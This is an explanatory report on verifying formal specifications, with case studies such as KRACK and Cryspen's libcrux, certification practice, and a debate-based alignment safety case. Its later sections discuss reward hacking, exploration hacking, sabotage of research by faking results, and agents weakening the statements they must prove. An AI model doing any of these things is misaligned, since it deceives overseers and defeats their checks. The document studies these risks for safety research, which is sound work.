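| find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | accept the input | one that requires every number to be larger than the last |
| find 2 in 3, 2, 3 | reject the input | one that checks the list's length but not its order |
| find 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; answer −1 | accept the answer | one that forgets the "not there" case |
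| find 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30; answer 3 | reject the answer | one that allows any position holding a 20 |

Wrong examples are harder to collect than right ones. Agarwal and colleagues took theirs largely from Codeforces, a programming contest site where competitors write inputs designed to break each other's programs. When OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex wrote specifications for 581 contest problems, 77% of the specifications accepted everything they should have, but only 58% also rejected everything they should have.

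In *VerusEval*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how many faulty specifications such examples miss. They started from specifications they had proved correct relative to a reference, loosened or tightened one condition in each, and kept 943 altered versions that still verified. The examples exposed 771 of them. In one task, the alteration removed the condition that a list's stated length *N* is positive. Every invalid input in the test set also had a list whose real length differed from *N*, so the loosened specification rejected them all. A better set would include invalid inputs that each break only one condition.

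The examples caught none of the 72 postconditions that Wang and colleagues had made stricter. Suppose a task allows any position that holds a 20, but the specification requires the first such position. If the program always returns the first, all its outputs satisfy the specification and none can show that it is too strict. To reveal the error, someone has to supply a different correct answer, such as the position of a later 20.

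### Proving what ought to follow

Another check is to have a prover derive a statement that should follow from a correct specification. For example, a sorted list should be as long as the original. The prover can't derive this from "the output is in increasing order", and the failure points to the missing condition. The prover can also be used to check that the specification allows at most one output for each input. Sorting whole numbers has only one right answer, so the repaired specification passes, while the original fails because it allows infinitely many outputs. Reid's team at Arm found twelve errors in a processor specification with checks of this general kind, but they work only if somebody thinks of the right consequence to test.

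A specification can also be true only because its assumptions can never hold. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), a blog post by the company Runtime Verification, describes an example from a test of AI translators. A translator was given the deliberately false statement that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 9 × 5 = 45. The translator wrote the statement as a theorem in Lean but declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and a prover can prove it.

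To find such cases, engineers ask a prover to derive a contradiction from the assumptions, or look for at least one input that satisfies them all. They also check that the postcondition rules out some outputs. Wang and colleagues found contradictory assumptions or a postcondition that excluded nothing in only 104 of 7,081 AI-written programs that had passed verification. The check takes little effort and its alarms are reliable, but it catches only specifications that are completely empty, so it would pass a sorting specification that requires only that the output be in increasing order.

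### Altering the program

A tester can check a specification by leaving it unchanged and adding a bug to the program, as Fonseca's team did with IronFleet. If a sorting program that drops its last item still passes verification, the specification doesn't rule out that error. AlphaVerus, a 2025 system in which a language model writes verified code, tries to write a trivial program that meets each specification, such as one that always returns an empty list.

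Some alterations leave a program correct, so an altered program that still verifies doesn't always indicate a fault in the specification. A failed proof is also ambiguous, because the old proof may no longer fit the changed code. An actual output that the specification rejects is better evidence that the specification covers the error.

### Comparing two specifications

If a task has two separately written specifications, a prover can try to show that each implies the other. One of Wang and colleagues' tasks was to return a shortest list from a collection. An AI-written specification required the result to have the minimum length but didn't require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1], [2] and [3], it would accept [9]. The reference specification implies the AI's version, but not the other way round, which shows that the AI's version is looser.

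A mismatch between a reference specification and an AI-written one doesn't show which is wrong. Wang and colleagues picked out 61 of their 762 reference specifications for review, mostly because specifications from several models differed from the reference in the same way, and reviewers found likely defects in 36. One reference for finding the smallest number in an array didn't require the answer to be in the array, although all eleven verified AI-written versions did. After the researchers repaired the reference, ten of the eleven were provably equivalent to it.

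Agreement isn't conclusive either, since two authors can misread an ambiguous request in the same way. This is more likely if both are copies of one language model.

Often the only description of the task besides the formal specification is the original request in English. Amster and colleagues' tool, claimcheck, therefore turns the specification back into English. One model translates it without seeing the request, and a second compares the translation with the request. In one test, the request was to remove the front element of an array, but the specification removed the last one, so 7, 8, 9 would become 7, 8 instead of 8, 9. The first model's translation described the result as missing its last element, and the second model detected the mismatch.

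They scored the tool by averaging the share of faithful specifications it accepted and the share of faulty ones it rejected. Across four formal languages, it scored 88% to 93%, while the same judge scored 80% to 84% when shown the request and the specification together. At most about half of that gain came from better instructions. With Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge, a direct comparison scored 91% to 95%, and adding a translation helped little. The test was also fairly easy in two of the languages, where more than 80% of the faulty specifications were simply the opposite of the correct one.

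### A library that fails on the second read

A specification can pass all these checks and still describe too little of how people will use a program. In the proofs by Anthropic and Theorem, each specification came from an existing fuzz harness, which usually makes a single fixed series of calls. Lim and colleagues illustrate the danger with a small library of a kind that many programs use. Its three functions open a stream of bytes, read some of them into a buffer, and close the stream.

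The harness opens a stream, requests all its bytes at once (64 bytes for a 64-byte stream, for example), and closes it. This is safe for a stream of any length, so a prover can show that the harness never crashes. But the proof doesn't cover clients that read the stream in pieces, which is also legal.

1. The client asks for 40 bytes. The library copies bytes 0 to 39 and moves its position to 40.
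2. The client asks for another 40. Only 24 remain, so the library should reduce the request to 24.
3. Instead, it compares the request with the stream's total size. Since 40 is less than 64, it leaves the request alone.
4. The library copies bytes 40 to 79, which takes it 16 bytes past the end.

Lim and colleagues propose replacing the fuzz harness with what they call a verification harness, which treats its input as a list of instructions. One byte chooses between open, read and close, and the next supplies a number such as the length to read. The harness skips illegal steps, such as reading from a closed stream. Every input therefore corresponds to some legal client, and a proof that the harness never crashes should cover all such clients. No such proof exists for the faulty library, because one input causes the harness to make the two 40-byte reads.

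AI agents work out the library's rules from its code and documentation. They write the rules about order, such as "read only after opening", in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Other agents write the harness and check it against these rules, and people then review the result.

For 29 of the libraries in the Anthropic and Theorem project, the new harnesses call an average of 89.3% of the available functions, compared with 22.1% for the fuzz harnesses. For cJSON, a widely used library for reading data files, the figure rises from 6.5% to 100%. These percentages don't show how many ways a harness combines the functions. But the researchers also found new bugs when they used the new harnesses for ordinary testing, which suggests that the extra coverage matters.

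Nobody has yet shown that agents can prove these harnesses at scale, and Lim and colleagues released them as open challenges. A fuzz harness makes one fixed series of calls from a fresh start, so a prover can follow it step by step. A verification harness allows a series of any length, so the prover has to find an invariant, a statement that stays true after every legal call. In the example, the invariant is that the position never exceeds the size of the stream. The second 40-byte read breaks it by moving the position to 80. Real libraries keep much more complex data between calls, and the proof has to describe it at the level of machine code. The method doesn't yet handle libraries that run several threads or call back into the client's code.

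A verification harness is also a specification, and it can be wrong. Lim and colleagues' example harness calculates each read length as a remainder after division by 64, so it never requests a full 64 bytes, although its own rules allow that. It also stores the length of a stream in one byte, so it never opens a stream longer than 255 bytes. A proof that relies on this harness would miss any bug that appears only in those cases. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, two major cryptographic libraries with more than 2,000 functions each, because people couldn't properly review a harness of that size.

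### The KRACK attack on Wi-Fi

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that protected most Wi-Fi networks. It exploited the four-message handshake in which a device and an access point agree on a fresh encryption key. Stanford researchers had published a security proof of that handshake in 2005, showing, among other things, that the key stays secret and that the device and access point authenticate each other.

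The device starts using the key when it receives the third message. If the access point doesn't receive the fourth message, it resends the third, and the device installs the same key a second time. An attacker can cause this by blocking the fourth message. Reinstalling the key also resets a counter that is supposed to have a different value for every packet.

WPA2 combines the key and the counter to produce a stream of bits, then adds the stream to the data without carrying, so that 1 + 1 = 0. If the counter repeats, so does the stream. Suppose the attacker knows that one packet contains 0110 and sees it encrypted as 1100. The stream must be 1010. A later packet that uses the same stream and is encrypted as 0011 must then contain 1001. Some Android and Linux devices were much more exposed because they reinstalled an all-zero key, which let the attacker read everything they sent.

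Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that KRACK doesn't contradict the 2005 proof, because the attacker never learns the agreed key. The proof had no requirement about when a device installs the key, and its model didn't represent installation. The missing property was that a device must never encrypt two packets with the same key and the same counter. Trying to prove this as an expected consequence would have exposed the gap, but only if someone had thought of the property first. In 2020 Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger modelled the counters and key installation in detail and proved that the corrected protocol resists attacks of this kind.

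### The dispute over Cryspen's specification

A dispute in February 2026 concerned an incorrect specification for a correct program. Cryspen, which develops formal verification tools, maintained the cryptographic library libcrux at the time. Libcrux implements ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys that is designed to resist quantum computers. Symbolic Software, a security consultancy, reported that Cryspen's formal specification of ML-KEM contained a wrong constant.

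The constant is used in decompression, which turns a *d*-bit number *y* back into a number below 3,329. The correct result is 3,329 × *y* / 2ᵈ, rounded to the nearest whole number. The standard way to round is to add half the divisor before dividing and then drop the remainder.

correct: (3,329 × *y* + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ

Cryspen's specification: (3,329 × *y* + 1,664) / 2ᵈ

The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down. It belongs in the compression formula, which divides by 3,329, and somebody had apparently copied it into the decompression formula. With four bits, decompressing 0 should give 8/16, which rounds down to 0. The specification gives 1,664/16 = 104. Running the specification on this example would have revealed the mistake.

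The two formulas disagree on every input at four of the five sizes that ML-KEM uses: 1, 4, 5 and 10 bits. At the fifth size, 11 bits, the divisor is 2,048, the error is less than a third of a unit, and the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. Symbolic Software wrote that the formulas disagree on every input at all five sizes, which is incorrect for 11 bits.

The program used the correct formula. In separate ML-KEM tests by Symbolic Software (2026), libcrux passed 54, failed none and skipped 24. The mistake had survived since August 2024 because, according to Symbolic Software, Cryspen's build settings made the proof checker accept the proof connecting this part of the code to the specification without checking it. That check should have failed, since correct code can't match a wrong formula. Symbolic Software's main complaint was that Cryspen's documentation still listed the module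 as fully verified. Symbolic Software also reported a missing step in the specification of encryption, and a false lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers fit in one bit.

Cryspen's chief research scientist set out the company's general position in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), published shortly before Symbolic Software reported the constant. Bhargavan explains that the guarantees cover only the verified modules, that libcrux is still a pre-release version, and that its repository documents which properties are proved. In Bhargavan's experience, bugs turn up in the unverified parts while large verified parts stay free of them. Bhargavan also acknowledges that specifications can be wrong. The team behind HACL*, an older verified library, twice found specification errors in nine years of use and had to change the code and proofs. Bhargavan wrote of libcrux,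 "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code", and invited readers to report any.

*Verification Theatre*, a Symbolic Software paper (Kobeissi, 2026), later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Four were in specifications and proofs. The other nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the Signal messaging app. Symbolic Software (2026) also found two places where libcrux's digital signature code departed from the standard. Cryspen fixed both on 4 March and credited the discoverer.

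The count supports Bhargavan's view that most bugs occur outside the verified code. Whether it refutes the claim about verified code depends on what "verified" means. The two errors in the ML-KEM specification didn't make the program compute anything wrong. But Symbolic Software has the better argument about modules whose proofs nobody runs, since they aren't verified in any useful sense.

### How often AI-written specifications are faithful

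AI systems now write many specifications along with the programs and proofs, so several groups have measured how often these specifications match the request. Two benchmarks from 2025 compare each specification with a reference written in Lean. CLEVER requires the model to prove that its specification is equivalent to a hidden reference, so a model with a correct specification still fails if it can't find the proof. Verina accepts either a proof or a set of tests. In Verina's original results, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote a correct specification for 51.0% of tasks.

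The results from 2026 are better for some models, though the groups used different tasks and different standards.

| Study | Models | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro | passes all right and wrong examples | 77.8% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | GPT-5.3-Codex; Claude Opus 4.6 | the same | 57.8%; 51.1% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | three models with downloadable weights | the same | 21.5% to 25.5% |
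| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o and models from DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba | provably equivalent to the reference | 46.8% of those that verified |

All these models are less capable than the best ones available in December 2026, which probably do better. Agarwal and colleagues also limited each attempt to $2.50 and 75 minutes, and some attempts failed because the specification didn't compile.

Passing every example is a weaker standard than being equivalent to the reference specification. Of the specifications that passed all of Wang and colleagues' examples, only 63.2% were proved equivalent to the reference. The share that match what was intended is probably higher, because a prover can fail to find a proof that exists and some references were wrong.

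Writing a specification seems to be a separate skill from writing a program. Agarwal and colleagues took 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification and asked the model to write an ordinary Python program for each. It solved 153. This may be because a program has to handle only the inputs it gets, while a specification also has to exclude every wrong answer.

Success at verification is also a poor guide to whether a specification is faithful. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the verifier's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher for DeepSeek-Reasoner's programs than for Llama's, but the two models' specifications did not clearly differ in quality. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for finished proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it must prove. They also describe a case in which researchers asked Claude to specify how Etcd, a widely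 used distributed database, implements the Raft protocol. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper from memory. That specification passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code.

Having another model review a specification helps, but its approval can't be relied on. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of 191 that were demonstrably wrong. Human-supervised collections of specifications have faults too. Researchers who built a 2025 benchmark for verified programming read its specifications by hand and judged about a tenth too weak and another sixth badly translated.

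### Specifying that a system causes no harm

People can label examples of sorted lists and recognise a specification's wrong consequences because they agree on what a sorted list is, but they disagree about what counts as harm. If a warehouse robot stops for a worker and blocks a fire exit for a minute, some people would call that harmful and others wouldn't, so nobody can write a set of right answers that everyone accepts.

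Engineers usually replace the general requirement with a list of specific ones, such as "the robot never touches a person while moving faster than 0.3 m/s". All the checks above work on such a list, but the guarantee doesn't cover harms that nobody listed.

A more ambitious approach is to define harm mathematically. In 2022 Jonathan Richens, Rory Beard and Daniel Thompson proposed a definition that compares what happened to a person with what would have happened otherwise. Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover untreated. Treatment A cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, so 60% + 40% × 50% = 80% recover. Treatment B cures 80% and kills the other 20%. A specification that mentions only recovery rates can't distinguish the two treatments. But half of the patients killed by B would have recovered without treatment, so by this definition B harms 10% of patients and A harms nobody.

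The amount of harm depends on the baseline, which somebody has to choose. If doctors would otherwise have given treatment A, and the two treatments' effects are independent, then 80% of the patients killed by B would have recovered, so B harms 16% of the patients who receive it. The calculation also needs a causal model, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment.

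Other proposals try to learn the requirement from people's judgements. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human choices between pairs of short video clips. The method needs no written definition of the requirement, but it learns what looks right to the judges. A simulated hand meant to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only seemed to hold the ball.

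Comparisons can also help people choose between written specifications. ARTEMIS, a tool described by Amster and colleagues, shows the user a short sequence of events that one reading of a requirement allows and another forbids, and the user says whether it is acceptable. For the warehouse robot, "safe" might mean that it stops before touching anyone, or that it stops at least half a metre away. A worker who sees it stop 10 cm from someone's knees can choose between the two meanings without reading any formulas.

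When people disagree about what an AI system should do, someone has to combine their answers. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for an AI system. The two organisations collected 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes, and trained a language model on principles that had broad support across groups of voters. The principles are written in ordinary English, so a proof would still need a formal version of each. Voters who agree that an AI system should avoid harm may also disagree about specific cases, such as the robot in front of the fire exit.

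## Expert review and safety cases

No experiment can show that a team has thought of every hazard, or that a 1% error rate is acceptable for a particular job. People have to judge premises like these, as seL4's developers do when they review unverified assembly code by hand. Two long-established certification schemes specify what a reviewer receives and must decide.

### Assumptions in a security evaluation

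Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems and smart cards. The developer writes a security target, which lists the threats the product should resist and the assumptions about its surroundings, such as "only authorised staff can reach the machine". An independent laboratory evaluates the product against this document, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate.

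The developer may make assumptions only about the product's surroundings, because the evaluator has to assess the product's own behaviour. For each assumption, the developer names a measure that the customer must take, such as keeping the machine in a locked room. The evaluator then decides whether customers could tell if each assumption is true at their own site, whether the measures are sufficient, and whether the manual explains them. The customer, not the evaluator, has to check that the assumptions are true.

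Customers can easily overlook the assumptions behind a certificate. In 2002 Microsoft obtained a security certificate for Windows 2000. One of its assumptions was that every computer the system communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. A machine connected to the internet didn't meet this condition, but a customer who saw only the certificate wouldn't have known.

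### Proofs in aircraft software

Aviation authorities assess software against the DO-178C guidance. A supplement, DO-333, explains how developers can use proofs in place of some reviews and tests. Brown, Delseny and colleagues, members of the group that drafted DO-333, wanted to make formal methods a recognised route to certification. The reviewer assesses the formal models, the results and a justification of the method.

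- The notation must have a precise mathematical meaning.
- The method must be sound. AbsInt's *Relation to safety standards*, a page by a maker of analysis tools, quotes the definition: a sound method never reports a property as true when it is false.
- The formal statement must express the original requirement correctly.
- The developer must have described and justified every assumption, including those about the computer and the range of the input data.

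Suppose a developer proves that a calculation never overflows, assuming that the airspeed is between 0 and 500 knots. Under Common Criteria, the developer could pass this assumption on to the customer, but under DO-333 the developer has to justify it, perhaps by showing that the sensor unit rejects other values. The developer must still test the compiled program on the aircraft's computer.

Cofer and Miller's *DO 333 case studies* gives examples of this evidence for a flight guidance system. The examples use theorem proving, model checking (which explores every state a model can reach) and abstract interpretation (which calculates limits on a program's possible values). They cover individual objectives and don't amount to a complete certification.

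### Safety cases and defeaters

*New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) describes all safety certification as examining an argument that evidence justifies certain claims. A safety case is that argument written out, so a theorem can support one step while measurements support others. A case that the warehouse robot won't hit anything might contain the following steps.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater | Response |
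|---|---|---|---|
| the modelled robot stops within 1.5 m | machine-checked proof | the proof checker has a bug | recheck with another checker |
| the brakes and floor give at least 2 m/s² | 3,000 recorded stops | someone mops the floor | close wet aisles to the robot |
| the sensor registers every obstacle at 1.5 m | trials with many objects | a raised fork is above its field of view | add a higher sensor |
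| these three claims are enough | engineers' hazard review | people walk towards the robot | none yet |

A defeater is a reason a step might fail. The defeater in the last row has no answer, so the case is incomplete even though the proof is correct and the other claims have support.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a stricter form of safety case, requires a search for defeaters. Bloomfield and Rushby want each step to be deductive wherever possible, so that the higher claim must be true if the lower ones are. A finished case also records the defeaters it has answered, so later reviewers can see which doubts were considered. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) adds that reviewers can build counter-cases, which argue that the system is unsafe, to offset the tendency to look only for support.

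Turning the result into a single probability is harder. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to AI, cites a finding by Graydon and Holloway that methods for doing this can give implausible results. Bloomfield and Rushby think their conservative method avoids the problem because they apply it only to cases that reviewers have already judged sound. But they say its figures mean little in absolute terms and are useful only for comparisons.

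### A safety case for an AI researcher

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a hypothetical AI agent that does research for its developer and is slightly more capable than people. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The agent works in an offline data centre for about 12 hours at a time and produces a paper, and then the developer resets the data centre.

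People couldn't check all of this work directly, so the developer trains the agent through debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, and a judge rewards the winner. The safety case makes four main claims.

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives correct answers in most cases.
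3. The error rate stays low in use, because training continues.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to serious harm.

A theorem supports part of the second claim, and the rest needs experiments and judgement. Buhl and colleagues list reasons to doubt each claim, leave the evidence for some steps blank, and conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for trying to justify systems after developers have built them. In established practice, engineers use the safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies less to this sketch, which describes a system that doesn't exist yet and identifies the research it would need.

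### The debate theorem

In earlier versions of debate, one system splits its argument into smaller claims and its opponent picks one to attack. A dishonest system can win by hiding the flaw where neither side can find it. Suppose it claims a huge number is prime, when the number is the product of two large primes. It splits the possible factors up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. A quick test shows the number isn't prime, so one of the ten claims must be false, but finding out which could take far too long.

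Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw.

1. A prover answers a yes-or-no question, and an estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into smaller claims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims. If these imply that its first probability was wrong in the direction the prover named, the prover gains a reward proportional to the error. If they imply the opposite, the prover loses.
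4. The prover picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process with larger rewards.
5. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the estimator's new probabilities.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. In the prime number example, the estimator can give each of the ten claims a 90% probability. The prover can't reliably gain from this, because it can't identify the false claim either.

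Informally, the theorem is that a prover does best by answering correctly, provided it can support its answers with arguments that small errors don't overturn. For the exact version, let *A*(*x*) be the prover's answer to question *x* and *L*(*x*) the correct one. Each claim splits into *q* smaller claims, and the argument is *d* levels deep. Let β = ε/ρᵈ⁺¹, where ε sets the error rate and ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to errors. The theorem has three conditions.

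- **Provability:** for all but a fraction β of questions, a single strategy available to the prover correctly answers the question and every smaller claim.
- **Stability:** for all but a fraction β of questions, if each smaller claim's answer is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρδ, even if the errors coincide.
- **Equilibrium:** the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, and neither could raise its average reward by more than some α < β by changing strategy.

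Under these conditions,

P[*A*(*x*) = *L*(*x*)] > 1 − 5ε

With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and *d* = 3, the prover is right more than 95% of the time. But β is then 0.01/4⁴, so provability and stability may each fail on only about one question in 25,600. Both systems must also be within 0.00004 of their best possible average reward, where the maximum reward per round is 1. A developer would need very good evidence to claim that training had met these conditions.

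### Whether training reaches equilibrium

The theorem describes an equilibrium but doesn't show that training will find it. Buhl and colleagues offer only weak evidence that it will, namely that efficient methods exist for simpler games whose strategies fit in a table. The estimator may also need much more computing power than the prover. The bound on its size includes a factor of 2³𐞥, which is about 69 billion when *q* is 12, although a much smaller estimator might be enough in practice.

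To test this premise, researchers could train both systems on questions with known answers. They could then freeze the prover and keep training the estimator until the prover's reward stops falling. Against a good estimator, the prover's average reward can't exceed its accuracy divided by ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small error term, so a high reward would show that the prover is usually right.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained the prover and estimator on questions about long passages, using language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The estimator's accuracy stayed near 60%, and the prover's behaviour hardly changed. The prover often broke a claim into statements that had little to do with it. These results show that setting up the right incentives isn't enough to make a model learn the game. Guan and Hou blame a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and the way neural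 networks learn. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because the models were small, the debates were shallow, and the estimator was trained directly on labels from another AI model rather than on the game's rewards.

Larger models have done better in a simpler game. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on mathematics questions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, and its accuracy fell after peaking at 72.6%. With a critic arguing against each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%. This is good evidence that debate can improve training, but the game didn't involve smaller claims or probabilities, so it didn't test the theorem's equilibrium.

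### Whether the models explore

Reinforcement learning strengthens only behaviour that a model produces during training. If the estimator never produces its best counterarguments, the prover's reward in the test above could stop falling even though a better estimator exists. A model might withhold them deliberately to avoid a change in its behaviour, which researchers call exploration hacking.

Buhl and colleagues therefore require an "exploration guarantee", evidence that neither system is passing up large rewards, but nobody yet knows how to provide one. They suggest taking many samples from a trusted model and using the best to estimate the available reward. They also suggest building models that deliberately hold back and testing proposed countermeasures on them. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models they had trained to hold back could resist reinforcement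 learning, although monitoring could detect them. Success against models built for an experiment is encouraging, but a model that developed the behaviour by itself might be harder to catch.

### Whether human judgements are good enough

The theorem defines the correct answer, *L*(*x*), as the one that follows from people's judgements of the smallest claims. If those judgements are wrong, a prover can satisfy the theorem and still give false answers. Random mistakes should average out over training, but the prover learns to exploit systematic ones. Researchers can look for systematic mistakes by running debates about questions with known answers and seeing what misleads the judges.

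Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate with 507 human judgements about little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, which isn't far above the 50% that guessing would give. Questioning a single AI adviser didn't help. Weighted voting among several judges did better than debate alone, at 65.3%.

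Because people couldn't judge every debate, the sketch would use an AI model to imitate human judges, which adds the premise that the model judges as they would. AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance.

Debaters can also exploit a judge's weaknesses. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people judged debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick such as jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved judgements towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers had kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average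 trick is probably less effective. But training would also select for tricks that work, much as this filtering did. When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, their critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate. A limit of up to 150 words solved this but left less room for useful explanation.

The premise may become harder to satisfy as models improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared debate with three other oversight games. Debate did better than the others at a given gap in ability, but every method became less successful as the system under oversight grew stronger.

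### Whether the arguments are stable

Suppose 8 of 12 studies support a drug, and the conclusion is that more than half do. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong to overturn it. If each has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, this happens about 0.3% of the time. In the worst case, errors come in pairs. If there is a 4% chance that a random two of the eight are wrong together, each study still has only a 1% chance of error, but the conclusion is wrong 4% of the time, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 12 steps that must all be right, each with a 1% chance of error, it can fail up to 12% of the time, and ρ is 12.

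The first version of the theorem relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable, but human judgements can't confirm that pieces of evidence are independent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already acknowledged this problem when someone outside the field worked through it in a forum post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*. The current definition avoids the problem by allowing for errors that coincide.

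Researchers could measure ρ directly where they know the right answers. A step with 12 smaller claims has only 4,096 combinations of answers, so they could check which ones change the conclusion and calculate the worst case. There is little evidence so far. Buhl and colleagues leave this part of their safety case blank, and Guan and Hou recorded only whether smaller claims were relevant, which is a different property from ρ.

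An unstable argument should make the method less useful but no less safe. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a good estimator can stop a prover from earning the full reward for wrong answers even when the argument is unstable. However, the prover may also lose when its answer is right if it has no stable argument for it.

### Whether the remaining errors are tolerable

A small average error rate is reassuring only if no single error, or small group of errors, can do serious harm. Buhl and colleagues assume that sabotaging a research paper takes at least *Z* bad actions. Suppose *Z* is 30 and the agent takes 1,000 actions per run with a 1% error rate. If errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in one run is less than one in a million. But an agent that wanted to cause harm could make 30 errors in a third of its runs and none in the others. Its average would still be 1%, and it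 could sabotage a third of its papers.

To estimate *Z*, a developer could ask people or another AI system to sabotage papers in the same data centre and count how many bad actions they need to get past the checks. Buhl and colleagues report no such trials and propose to rely on threat modelling (working through how an attack might proceed). They also warn that *Z* may fall as the agent becomes more capable, and that errors could accumulate across runs if the agent gets round the resets. The safety case also depends on the data centre being isolated, and a premise of this kind failed in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

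The argument fails if a single action could be catastrophic, because even a 0.1% error rate allows about one error in every 1,000 actions. Buhl and colleagues expect that a single action by the most dangerous systems could be catastrophic.

### How often reviewers miss flaws

The debate theorem shows that experts can overlook a serious mistake. The preprint appeared in June 2025, and its main theorem contained an error that came from the definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors on the corrected version, dated July 2026. For about a year, any safety case that cited the theorem would have relied on a flawed result.

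Industrial reviews have missed false premises too. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where a speed-related value had always been small enough to fit in 16 bits. Ariane 5 accelerated faster, so the value became too large and the software failed to convert it to a 16-bit number. The inquiry board found that the project's reviews had not fully analysed the software's limitations.

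A safety case can also be little more than paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case had missed key dangers and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. An independent adviser had still supported it. Many people involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A compulsory search for defeaters is meant to counter this kind of bias.

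Controlled studies of scientific peer review give a rough idea of how much a careful reader misses. In 2008 Sara Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*, who found 2.58 of them on average. At that rate, a journal would need nine reviewers for a 95% chance of catching a given error, and more if reviewers tend to miss the same ones. Reviewers also disagree with each other. In 2021 the machine learning conference NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees, which reached different decisions on 23% of them. If the committees had chosen the same share of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 35%.

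Safety-case reviewers may do better because they usually have more time and can question the developer, but there is less evidence about how well they do. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* cites interviews with 19 practitioners about how they gain confidence in a case, but interviews can't show how often that confidence is justified.

### What METR could see

A reviewer's verdict also depends on access to evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. The argument is structured like a safety case, though it is informal and not a proof. One of its eight main claims about misalignment is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe, widespread misalignment that the company hasn't noticed. Four narrower claims support this one, based partly on tests and on experience with earlier models. Another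 main claim is that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient, which is the same kind of judgement as the one in the last row of the robot's table.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but had no wider access to Anthropic's evidence. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither.

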